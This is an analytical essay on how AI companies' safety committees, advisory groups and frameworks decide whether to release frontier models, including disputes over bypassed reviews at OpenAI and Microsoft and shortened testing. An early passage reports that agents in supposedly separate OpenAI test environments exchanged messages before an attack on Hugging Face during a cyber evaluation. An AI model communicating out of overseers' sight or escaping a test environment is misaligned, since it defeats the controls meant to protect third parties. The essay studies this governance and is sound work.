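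The same dependence affects what reaches the committee. Version 2 lets the SSC review an override, but it doesn't expressly require the chief executive to tell the committee when he rejects the SAG's advice. In 2024 OpenAI promised that its leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. Such a briefing could cover every test result but omit the disagreement, unless a director thought to ask about it.

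Not For Private Gain describes how an OpenAI team noticed agents from supposedly separate test environments exchanging messages as early as May 2026, but didn't understand the significance. On 27 June, the company's responders linked suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. The attack on Hugging Face came in July. OpenAI has said that the SSC oversees its investigation of the incident. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. If it learned of them only during the investigation, it had no chance to prevent the attack.

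In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to the SSC. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later worked on testing frontier models for the US government. If none of the four earlier members has left, the committee now has five. Christiano is only a non-voting observer on the for-profit board, so his appointment appears to satisfy a promise to the attorneys general that two directors, including the SSC's chair, would sit only on the nonprofit board by late October 2026. Shortly before the appointment, Not For Private Gain had complained that OpenAI had not yet named the second director.

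Christiano is unusually blunt about the risks of AI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, stressing that these were subjective estimates. He didn't think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Someone with those views is unlikely to approve a launch as a formality. But according to the Foundation's announcement, he will keep his government job and recuse himself there from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations, so his appointment doesn't obviously solve the shortage of time. The announcement doesn't mention any staff for the committee.

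### Who stands above the committee?

The nonprofit's full board is the most obvious candidate to overrule the SSC, which is one of its committees. The public terms don't explain what would happen if a majority of directors disagreed with an SSC order to halt a release. Most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the for-profit board. Not For Private Gain adds that two directors who joined both boards after the restructuring, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

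Shareholders can remove directors of the for-profit company by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the directors in any twelve months. This power doesn't extend to members of the SSC, because the committee belongs to the nonprofit, but it could still discourage a member who sits on both boards from annoying shareholders.

The nonprofit has money at stake too. At the restructuring it held about 26% of the company, worth around $130 billion, and a warrant that will bring it more shares if the company's value grows at least tenfold in 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the deadline rewards speed and could bias the SSC. The concern is reasonable, although the directors don't personally receive the nonprofit's gains, and a catastrophe would also hurt the share price.

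The attorneys general can intervene if the nonprofit's directors neglect their duties, for example by letting a dangerous release go ahead for commercial reasons. Senior executives must be available to meet them at least quarterly, and a committee of the nonprofit's board must be available twice a year. OpenAI must also give 21 days' notice of any transaction that narrows the nonprofit's rights over the company. These powers suit slow problems, such as an attempt to weaken the SSC, but not a launch like Astra's, which came two days after the company confirmed that the model was Critical.

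OpenAI is reportedly planning a stock market listing for 2027 or sooner, which would test the whole structure. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that the SSC's contractual rights would survive the listing.

Even employees may have trouble working out who is responsible for overseeing safety. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni protested in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They addressed the protest to the SSC, the SAG and a "Mission Advisory Council" as the bodies responsible for safety oversight. Neither the Preparedness Framework nor the framework for regulators gives a council of that name any part in a release decision.

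### Anthropic's two officers and its trust

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, let two people decide whether the company could go ahead with a model. Under version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025, they were the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan, who was also a co-founder and the chief science officer. Before they decided, staff compiled a report on what the model could do and, if it might have crossed a threshold, another on the safeguards.

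If both officers have to agree, the Responsible Scaling Officer has a veto, which nobody on OpenAI's SAG has. The arrangement also makes it easy to see who is accountable. But both officers are senior executives and founders of the company seeking to release the model, and they are likely to share many of the same hopes for it. A ten-member advisory group has less power but may be more likely to include someone who objects.

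The Responsible Scaling Officer was also responsible for interpreting the policy and receiving employees' reports that the company had broken it. This gave one person a lot of authority, though complaints about the officer's own conduct went to the directors as a partial check.

The two officers had to share their decision and the evidence behind it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. Changes to the policy needed the board's approval after consultation with the trust. That requirement was stricter than OpenAI's version 2, under which the leadership decides on changes and the board may intervene afterwards.

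Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, and they hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of the directors at first and a majority over time. The trust's power over any particular launch is therefore indirect. Trustees who thought a model too dangerous could complain, or they could choose different directors when they next had the chance, and those directors could overrule or replace the chief executive. This process would be too slow to stop a launch that was only days away.

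OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has more direct power than Anthropic's trustees because it can halt a specific model. The trustees are more clearly separate from the business, since most SSC members have also sat on OpenAI's for-profit board. It is hard to say which arrangement would do better against a determined chief executive, but the SSC's power looks more useful for a launch planned for next week.

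Shareholders can change the trust. Anthropic disclosed at the outset that a large enough supermajority could alter the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and described this as a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong. While a few founders, employees and investors held the shares, outsiders could guess how such a vote might go. The share offering of November 2026 brought in a much wider group, many of whom probably bought the stock just to make money. The offering documents are the place to check how large the supermajority must be and whether the trust's right to elect directors changed with the listing.

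Another reason for caution is that Anthropic revised the policy in 2026, and also changed what it promises to do about dangerous models. The two officers, the board and the trust are the right places to look for the decision, but the duties described here come from the 2025 text and may have changed.

### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework mentioned several bodies that could review a model with dangerous capabilities. They included the AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, and the Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and head of responsibility Helen King. Google's Trust and Compliance Council could also take part. Such a model could go into general release only if the relevant body found its safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe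 enough for a particular use.

This sounds more like a decision than advice, which could make it stronger than the SAG's role. But the framework didn't specify which council would handle which model. A company that can choose among reviewers after seeing the results can choose the most sympathetic ones, though there is no evidence that Google has done this.

King also co-wrote the announcement of the framework's third version (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), which described a wider set of risks and a more refined process for assessing them. The company updated the announcement in April 2026. King's two roles show that a person who helps write the rules may also chair the body that applies them. This overlap brings expertise, but it also makes it harder for the reviewer to conclude that the rules are inadequate.

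### How platform firms fit model review into product review

Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were reviewing products long before they wrote frameworks for frontier models. A product review covers a particular use, such as whether a tool for screening job applicants treats them fairly, while a frontier review covers what a model could help the most malicious users do, such as design a weapon. A model can easily pass a frontier review and end up in a product that fails its product review.

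On the product side, Microsoft reviews what it calls "sensitive uses" of AI. Staff must report a planned use if it could affect someone's legal position or access to things like jobs and credit, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. The company's Office of Responsible AI then examines the case and gives the team guidance or requirements. The hardest cases can go to senior leaders. Because the planned use triggers the review, a fairly weak model that helps a hospital decide whom to treat first would qualify, while a much stronger one that summarises meetings might not.

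Under the frontier process that Microsoft published in February 2025, staff first check a model for early signs of dangerous capabilities in areas such as weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy, and test more deeply if they find any. They then send a recommendation to the executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, who make the final decision. This resembles OpenAI's arrangement, except that Microsoft's executives can be several levels below the chief executive. Microsoft's joint Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI added another layer of review for the models it covered.

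For a company like Microsoft, the two reviews can also happen at different firms. OpenAI may review a model under its own framework before Microsoft builds it into an office assistant, which Microsoft then has to review. Each firm has a reason to assume that the other has examined the difficult questions. A user may be harmed by a combination of model and assistant that neither firm's review examined.

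Under a 2019 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, which included a $5 billion penalty, Meta has to review the privacy risks of every new or changed product before launch. The settlement also required an independent privacy committee on Meta's board and regular certifications by its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Meta also reviews its products for other risks, and in 2025 it was planning to automate much of that work.

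No court order required Meta's frontier framework of February 2025. Under the framework, experts inside and outside the company assess whether a model could enable a catastrophe, and senior decision-makers review their findings. Meta promised not to release a high-risk model until it had reduced the risk, and to stop development if the risk was critical. The law required paperwork for a change to a photo-sharing feature, but the process for deciding whether to release a model that might help somebody make a weapon was voluntary.

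Product review also can't help much when Meta publishes a model's weights, as it has done with its Llama models, because other people then build the products and Meta doesn't see most of them. Meta has to rely on the frontier review alone to catch problems before release, since it can't recall the weights if it later learns that its reviewers were wrong.

Amazon develops its own models and sells access to other companies' models through its cloud business. In its 2025 framework, it commits not to deploy any of its own frontier models that exceed a critical capability threshold without appropriate safeguards. When Amazon offers an Anthropic model through its cloud, Anthropic does the main review of dangerous capabilities, and Amazon decides the terms of the offer.

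xAI, which supplies the models for Musk's social network X, relied more on numbers and individuals. In its framework of August 2025 it planned to make named "risk owners" responsible for particular dangers, and it set numerical limits for deployment. One was that a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions in its tests on subjects such as biological weapons. A limit like that is easier to check than OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. It still needs somebody with the authority to stop the launch when a model answers 2 in 20, and making an employee responsible for a risk doesn't necessarily give them that authority.

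## What happened at the Deployment Safety Board of OpenAI and Microsoft?

The Deployment Safety Board (DSB) that OpenAI shared with Microsoft also seems to have had more authority on paper than in practice. Former insiders describe three incidents in 2022 and 2023. In the first, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India before the DSB had approved it. In the second, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, allegedly told the company's directors that the DSB had approved three GPT-4 features when it had approved only one. In the third, Altman allegedly told his chief technology officer, Mira Murati, that lawyers had said a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, didn't need the DSB's review.

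The incidents involved two boards, the DSB and the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit, who briefly fired Altman in November 2023. Press accounts often combine the incidents into one story about Altman misleading "the board" on safety, but the evidence is much better for some of them than for others.

### The India test

On 23 November 2022, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum about a chatbot called Sydney, which had apparently replied "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) reported on the post three months later, after Bing's new chatbot had an equally disturbing conversation with the *New York Times* reporter Kevin Roose. It couldn't confirm that the replies were authentic, but Microsoft acknowledged that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing.

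The complaint doesn't prove that Microsoft was using GPT-4, because the user may have been talking to an earlier model. According to Semafor, Microsoft said in February 2023 that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, using "earlier models".

The claim about GPT-4 became public in June 2024, in a *New York Times* article that the NZ Herald reprinted. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI's governance division that April, said Microsoft had quietly tested a version of Bing in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4. Kokotajlo had heard from others that Microsoft didn't have the DSB's approval. He also said the DSB learned of the test only through reports of Bing acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider rollout.

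Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, disputed all this. He said that the India tests hadn't used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that Microsoft had first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had reviewed and approved it.

Microsoft's denial made Kokotajlo look unconvincing. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) called the India test his only specific complaint in the article and noted that Microsoft denied it. That was fair at the time, since readers had to weigh a former employee's second-hand account against a flat denial from the company that ran the test.

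But Shaw's statement about the model was wrong, and Microsoft later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. The date of that confirmation is hard to establish. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) places it after April 2026, when *The New Yorker* published a long investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. The NZ Herald's copy of the 2024 article contains only the denial. But Madhyamam isn't entirely reliable on the sequence of events, because it reports both that OpenAI had advised against the test and that OpenAI's leadership didn't know about it, which is hard to reconcile. Microsoft may therefore have corrected itself earlier, perhaps in 2024. As Madhyamam reports it, Microsoft confirmed only that it had used GPT-4, not that it lacked approval.

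Shaw's word "predecessor" is also puzzling, because Microsoft had earlier said that the joint DSB's processes dated from 2021 and that GPT-4 was among the models reviewed. Perhaps the processes came first and the board got its name and final form later. If so, Microsoft could argue that there was no formal DSB to bypass in 2022. But at least one OpenAI employee called the test "the breach", which suggests they thought it had broken a rule.

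That employee was talking to Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur and then an OpenAI director. According to *The New Yorker*'s account, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #16*, the employee pulled McCauley aside as she was leaving a board meeting and asked whether she knew what had happened in India. Altman hadn't mentioned it during the many hours he had spent briefing the directors. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, told the magazine that the incident "just was kind of completely ignored".

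Altman hid the test only if he knew about it at the time of that meeting. People usually tell the story as if he did. If he didn't, OpenAI's chief executive was unaware that a partner was testing the company's most advanced model on the public. A reply from OpenAI is hard to find. Windows Central writes that the company's lead counsel "refuted the allegations", which is too vague to settle the question. It could be a garbled reference to the GPT-4 Turbo dispute, in which OpenAI's top lawyer contradicted Altman.

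Rosie Campbell testified about the India test in May 2026 during *Musk v. Altman*, which concerned OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company. Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team until the company disbanded it in 2024, said Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 in India before the DSB had evaluated it. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she didn't think the model itself posed a huge risk, but said the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

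Campbell conceded on cross-examination that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI, so she doesn't seem to have been out to damage OpenAI. Her role makes it plausible that she knew about the test, although TechCrunch doesn't report how she learned of it.

Her point about precedent seems right. A company that already knows a model is harmless loses little by skipping the review, but in 2022 the review was how OpenAI and Microsoft were supposed to find that out. By the time Campbell spoke, more than three years after GPT-4's release, people knew roughly what it could do. A small trial might still deserve a lighter check than a worldwide launch. If so, the two companies should have agreed on the exemption beforehand, instead of Microsoft exempting itself.

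thezvi thinks the test did lasting harm because it put the idea of Sydney into the data that later models learn from. That seems more likely to have come from the public launch in February 2023, which produced far more published conversations.

### Three features and one approval

The second incident happened in the winter of 2022. The main source is *The Optimist*, a book about Altman by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, published in May 2025. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an excerpt based on insiders' accounts. Altman told the directors that the joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director who worked on AI policy, later learned that the committee had approved only one. She reportedly found out by asking for the documents.

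This evidence is weaker than that for the India test, because it comes from interviews, and neither the DSB's decisions nor the papers Toner saw are public. Toner's testimony also featured in *Musk v. Altman*, so a full transcript might add to it. For now, readers have to trust Hagey's sources, some of whom had fallen out with Altman.

TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025) concludes from the same account that Altman "misrepresented" the approvals. If Hagey's sources are right, what he told the directors was false, but he may not have known that. He might have heard that all three features were on track, or assumed that approval of one covered the others. A dated DSB decision on each feature, along with what Altman had received before the meeting, would largely settle whether he knew.

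It's also unclear whether the two unapproved features reached users before the DSB finished reviewing them. If they didn't, nobody skipped a review, but the directors' oversight would still have been weakened, because directors who believed the review was over would have had no reason to ask about its progress.

Altman doesn't seem to have answered this allegation in public. His known replies are about his honesty in general. *The New Yorker* reported that, in a call after they fired him, the directors pressed him to acknowledge a pattern of deception. People on the call remembered him saying, "I can't change my personality." Altman told the magazine he didn't recall saying this. When The Verge asked him why the directors had lost trust in him, he said that would be a better question for them.

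### GPT-4 Turbo and the missing legal advice

Murati gave evidence about the third incident in a recorded deposition, which the court in Oakland, California, heard on 6 May 2026. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) gives the fullest account. Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go through the DSB. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, that was true, she answered "No."

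She had checked with Jason Kwon, OpenAI's former general counsel and now its chief strategy officer. Kwon's account and Altman's "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the DSB.

On her account, this was a failed attempt at scoping out. Piedmont Exedra reports a different version from Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, who contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. Molo was questioning David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's team was paying as an expert witness. Schizer had to assume that Molo's facts were true and give an opinion on them, so his criticism of OpenAI doesn't confirm that the release happened that way.

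Murati's account deserves more weight than Molo's premise, at least if they were discussing the same model. Peters doesn't name the model in her testimony, but other accounts identify it as GPT-4 Turbo.

There are good reasons to believe Murati. She took part in the conversation, checked the claim at the time, and testified under penalty of perjury. She also wasn't trying to get rid of Altman in 2023. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that she wanted him to remain chief executive and pressed the directors to justify his firing more fully. However, she now runs a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab.

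Peters writes that, according to Murati, Altman "lied" to her. Murati herself used a milder word, "misalignment", for the gap between Altman's and Kwon's accounts. Altman could have misunderstood Kwon or spoken to a different lawyer. Still, Murati didn't treat it as an isolated mix-up. Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* that when Murati was asked whether Altman had been candid with her by the autumn of 2023, she paused for a long time and answered "not always". The best additional evidence would be sworn testimony from Kwon about what he told Altman.

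The directors probably learned of the dispute from Altman's executives. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He was afraid of Altman, so he sent his material to fellow directors in a form that would disappear. In *The New Yorker*, Farrow and Marantz describe this material and a separate set of notes by Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic. The alleged deceptions include misleading statements about safety requirements, possibly those for GPT-4 Turbo. But Farrow and Marantz write that neither collection contains conclusive evidence.

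The main press accounts of Altman's testimony do not include his reply to Murati's specific claim. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes Musk's lawyers using the words of Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* describes a trial about management styles and trustworthiness, in which a dispute over one model's review played a small part.

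### What the verdict decided

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI won the case on 18 May 2026 because the nine jurors found, after about two hours of deliberation, that Musk had missed a three-year deadline for suing. Their verdict wasn't based on rejecting any of this testimony, and they didn't rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission.

The verdict was advisory, so the decision was up to the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. She accepted the jury's verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, and his lawyer reserved the right to appeal, according to DW. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the jurors never reached the question of whether Microsoft had aided the alleged breach.

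So the verdict neither clears Altman over the DSB nor counts against him. Even a ruling on the merits might not have settled what Altman told Murati, because a jury could have decided Musk's claims about a charitable trust and unjust enrichment either way without addressing that question.

### Why the DSB was easy to get around

Microsoft could release a model to Bing's users without waiting for the DSB's approval. The two companies had agreed to obtain that approval, but the agreement evidently didn't stop the launch in India. OpenAI's objections also had limited effect outside the DSB. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI warned Microsoft about the risks of adding a chatbot based on the unreleased GPT-4 to Bing, but Microsoft went ahead.

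Microsoft was not necessarily reckless, since it had its own reviewers and may have judged a limited test to be the safest way to learn how the model behaved. But a joint board is supposed to prevent either company from making that judgement alone.

OpenAI's directors depended on Altman to tell them what was going on, and they missed more than the India test. TechCrunch reports that he also failed to inform them of the decision to launch ChatGPT. Shivon Zilis, a former director who now works for Musk's company Neuralink, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication. McCauley told the court that the directors "did not have a high degree of confidence at all" in the information reaching them.

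An unapproved test of the company's most powerful model seems important enough for a chief executive to report to the board, even if directors who meet a few times a year don't need to hear about every product test. The Safety and Security Committee now has what Not For Private Gain calls an effective approval right over releases, but its members can halt a launch only if they know about it.

Luck played a large part in what the directors learned. McCauley heard about India because an employee happened to approach her after a meeting. Toner had to ask for the paperwork behind a statement that most directors would have accepted. Murati's check was the most useful because it came before the model was released. She could ask the lawyer directly, and she was senior enough to send the model to the DSB when his answer didn't match Altman's.

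### How long the evidence took to come out

| Incident | When it happened | First known public account | Best public evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India test | 2022 | June 2024, from Kokotajlo | Campbell's testimony in May 2026 and Microsoft's confirmation that it used GPT-4 |
| GPT-4 feature approvals | Winter of 2022 | Spring 2025, from Hagey's book excerpt | Insiders' accounts, with no published DSB record |
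| GPT-4 Turbo | 2023 | April 2026 at the latest, in *The New Yorker* | Murati's deposition, played in May 2026 |

Sworn evidence about India took more than three years to reach the public, and Murati's account took well over two. By then OpenAI had replaced GPT-4 several times, so nobody could use the information to decide whether to trust the original release. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* points out that her allegation was already public before the trial. Her deposition strengthened the evidence for it.

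Part of the delay came from OpenAI's contracts, under which departing employees could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company. Fortune (2024) quotes Hilton, the researcher who later spoke to *The New Yorker* about India, as saying he signed such an agreement only to keep his equity. Kokotajlo refused to sign, risking shares worth about $1.7 million. OpenAI said in May 2024 that it would release former employees from these terms, and Kokotajlo made his allegation public the following month.

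OpenAI also had an earlier chance to establish the facts. It commissioned an outside investigation after Altman returned in 2023 but never published a report. *The New Yorker* found that directors received the results in oral briefings. Altman said he believed every director who joined after his return had received one, but a person with direct knowledge of the matter called that "an absolute, outright lie".

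## How can a release avoid a full review without breaking a written rule?

Microsoft's India test was easy to criticise because the two companies had agreed on a review and Microsoft apparently went ahead before it was complete. Most weakened reviews are harder to criticise. A company can decide that a model doesn't need the full process, give testers only a week, rewrite a rule before it applies, launch despite objections, or hand the review to software. AI companies did or planned all of these between 2023 and 2026, and they could usually say they had followed their own policies.

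### Deciding that a model isn't "frontier"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a family of models good at programming, to software developers on 14 April 2025. It published no system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that this was because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025).

The day after the launch, OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, which covers "every frontier model" that the company plans to release externally. The framework gives o1 and o3 as examples but doesn't define the term. In the accompanying announcement, OpenAI promised to publish its findings "with each frontier model release". A model that OpenAI doesn't call a frontier model therefore neither enters the review process automatically nor automatically gets a public report.

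Such a model can still need a review if it proves unexpectedly capable. But a footnote in version 2 makes this less likely for models derived from older ones. If OpenAI fine-tunes, distils or compresses a model it has already found to be below the High threshold, the result will "ordinarily" need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe its capabilities have increased significantly.

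In May OpenAI brought GPT-4.1 to paying ChatGPT subscribers and a smaller version to everyone. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, then gave a fuller explanation, reported in TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT* (2025). He wrote that GPT-4.1 didn't introduce new ways of interacting with a model or surpass o3 in intelligence, and that its safety considerations were "substantial" but different from those for frontier models.

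Heidecke's argument is reasonable. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* says that the company's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) found o3 below the High threshold in all three categories of dangerous capability, and a weaker model is unlikely to cross a threshold that a stronger one did not reach. But Heidecke was comparing general intelligence, while the thresholds concern particular abilities, and a model that is worse overall can be better at one of them. OpenAI also released o3 two days after developers got GPT-4.1, so nobody outside the company could have checked the comparison on the day GPT-4.1 launched.

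Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a policy group, told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1's better performance made a safety report more important. Risk does tend to rise with performance, though GPT-4.1's gains were mostly in programming, speed and efficiency.

OpenAI may still have reviewed GPT-4.1, since a company can review a model thoroughly without publishing a system card. On the day the model reached ChatGPT, OpenAI released more information about it and opened a Safety Evaluations Hub for the results of its internal tests. This suggests that OpenAI had tested GPT-4.1, but doesn't show who examined the results or when. The SAG decides whether a model is in scope when that is unclear, but OpenAI didn't say in either quoted explanation whether the SAG had done so for GPT-4.1.

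A published card can be misleading too. TechCrunch notes that OpenAI launched its "deep research" product weeks before publishing the card for it. In December 2024, the company drew criticism for a safety report with benchmark results from a different version of the model than the one it had deployed. Someone who checked only whether each release had a card would have counted both as properly reported.

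*Tests Suggest OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Is Less Aligned Than GPT-4o* describes how GPT-4.1 later looked worse than its predecessor in several independent evaluations. One set of results came after researchers had trained it further on insecure code. The SAG's job is to look for severe harm in a few categories, so a general decline in good behaviour might not have counted in a full review.

### Giving the testers a week

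A review can include every required step and still be too short to find much, because OpenAI's rules set no minimum time for testing.

GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. Testers compressed the evaluations into one week despite complaints from employees, according to a *Washington Post* report reprinted by the Sun Journal. The framework called for human evaluators, including biologists with doctorates, if the risks looked high enough. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, the company's leaders had set the launch date and invited staff to a party before testing began. One anonymous insider said they had "basically failed at the process."

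According to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*, OpenAI responded that the launch had been stressful for the safety team but that the company hadn't cut corners. Both accounts could be true. The employees themselves expected GPT-4o to pass, and nobody has shown that it should have failed. Many of them were upset that leaders had treated the result as settled before the testers had reached it.

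OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, published almost three months after the launch, confirms that the SAG reviewed the evaluations, but the sentence about the SAG gives no date for the review. Three of the four risk categories scored low, and persuasion was borderline medium. This is about as good an example as we have of a review that certainly happened but may have been inadequate.

Similar complaints followed in 2025. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* relayed a *Financial Times* report that testers who once had months now had days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* says they sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. One current tester called the cut "reckless" because more capable models call for more caution.

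| Model | Reported testing time | Evidence that a review took place |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (released 2023) | Six months | Microsoft named it among the models its joint board with OpenAI reviewed |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | One week for the tests of catastrophic risk | The system card mentions the SAG's review |
| Large models in early 2025 | Days, sometimes less than a week | The SAG reviewed o3 and o4-mini, released days after the *Financial Times* report |

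The comparison with GPT-4 is a bit unfair. In 2022 OpenAI was still working out what to test, and much of the six months probably went into developing tests that later teams could reuse. OpenAI made a version of this argument in the framework it published in April 2025. It said that reasoning models (which work through a problem before answering) let it release improvements more often, so it needed automated tests that could keep up, and slower, deeper studies to check that those tests were sound.

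That is a good reason for routine testing to get faster, but it doesn't show that a week is enough for the slower tests. Expert attackers need time to learn how a new model behaves, and a laboratory study can't be finished overnight. It isn't public whether anyone had time to request a deeper study of o3, or what they would have asked for.

TechCrunch's *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reports that the *Financial Times*' sources also alleged that many tests now used earlier versions of a model than the ones the public received. Testing an unfinished version saves time because training can continue in parallel, but the last stage of training could add an ability nobody has measured. OpenAI disputed that it was compromising on safety. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the shortened tests, a spokesperson referred it to the updated framework, which doesn't specify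 a number of days for testing.

Insiders may not find this much easier to judge. A former employee told Obsolete that they could never really tell what the company had promised or whether it had kept its promises, and that safety procedures were "very siloed."

### Changing the rule before it applies

Rules written in 2023 were partly guesses, and a company that never revised them would now be following some that make little sense. But the freedom to revise rules also lets a company remove a requirement shortly before it becomes burdensome.

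OpenAI's first framework allowed it to deploy only models whose risk was "medium" or lower once safeguards were in place. Version 2 dropped that limit, so OpenAI may release a model with High capability if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI said it made the change because the old score came from re-running capability tests on the safeguarded model, a method it now considered flawed. A model that refuses every dangerous question in a test may still answer one after a jailbreak, so it makes sense to examine each safeguard separately. But reviewers must now judge whether the safeguards are sufficient without a stated limit to apply.

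In another change, OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). OpenAI explained that persuasion didn't meet its new criteria for severe harm and that it would handle it through usage policies and investigations. GPT-4o had received its highest risk score in persuasion. There is no sign that this score prompted the change, but under the new version, a worse persuasion score for a later model would not have triggered a review.

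A more unusual clause lets OpenAI relax its safeguards after a rival releases a similarly dangerous model with weaker ones. Suppose a rival publishes a model that anyone can download and that can help an amateur make a pathogen. Blocking the same help in ChatGPT then prevents less harm, because a determined user will use the rival's model instead. OpenAI's safeguards would still frustrate biology students and slow down legitimate laboratories. Relaxing them might therefore do little additional harm while making ChatGPT more useful to these people.

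OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival rules out copying a careless competitor's safeguards. It doesn't prevent a gradual decline, because OpenAI only has to be slightly more careful than the least careful company. If three companies adopted the same clause, each could cite a less careful company to justify weakening its own safeguards.

The promise to stay "more protective" than a rival is also hard to carry out, because OpenAI has to know how well the rival's safeguards work, and companies don't share most of that information. OpenAI promised to "rigorously confirm" the situation first, which may make the clause almost unusable. It doesn't seem to have announced any adjustment under the clause by early December 2026.

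Version 2 also has a less noticeable provision that may matter more. In every ordinary safeguards review, the SAG is supposed to consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the risk from dangerous models that other companies have already made available. The SAG could therefore accept somewhat weaker safeguards because a rival's model is already available, and it isn't clear whether OpenAI would count that as an adjustment it has to announce.

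Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it told Business Insider that it would no longer abide by its commitment to pause, citing "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to stop developing and deploying if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger.

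Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argued that if one careful developer stops while the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

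In version 3.0, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could greatly speed up AI research. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for having contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic makes no promise to delay in the situation it seems to expect, where several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless.

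Version 3.0 of the policy changes what a review can conclude. Under the old policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had to decide whether the safeguards were adequate, and the company had to stop if they weren't. Under version 3.0, they can find that a model poses a serious risk, judge that the benefits justify it, and proceed. So a release that would have broken the policy in January 2026 might comply with it in March.

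The new version is stricter in some other ways. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on how risky other companies' models already are, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the risk report. Anthropic must also admit when it thinks a model poses significant risk in absolute terms. OpenAI's version 2 doesn't require directors to approve using its rivals clause.

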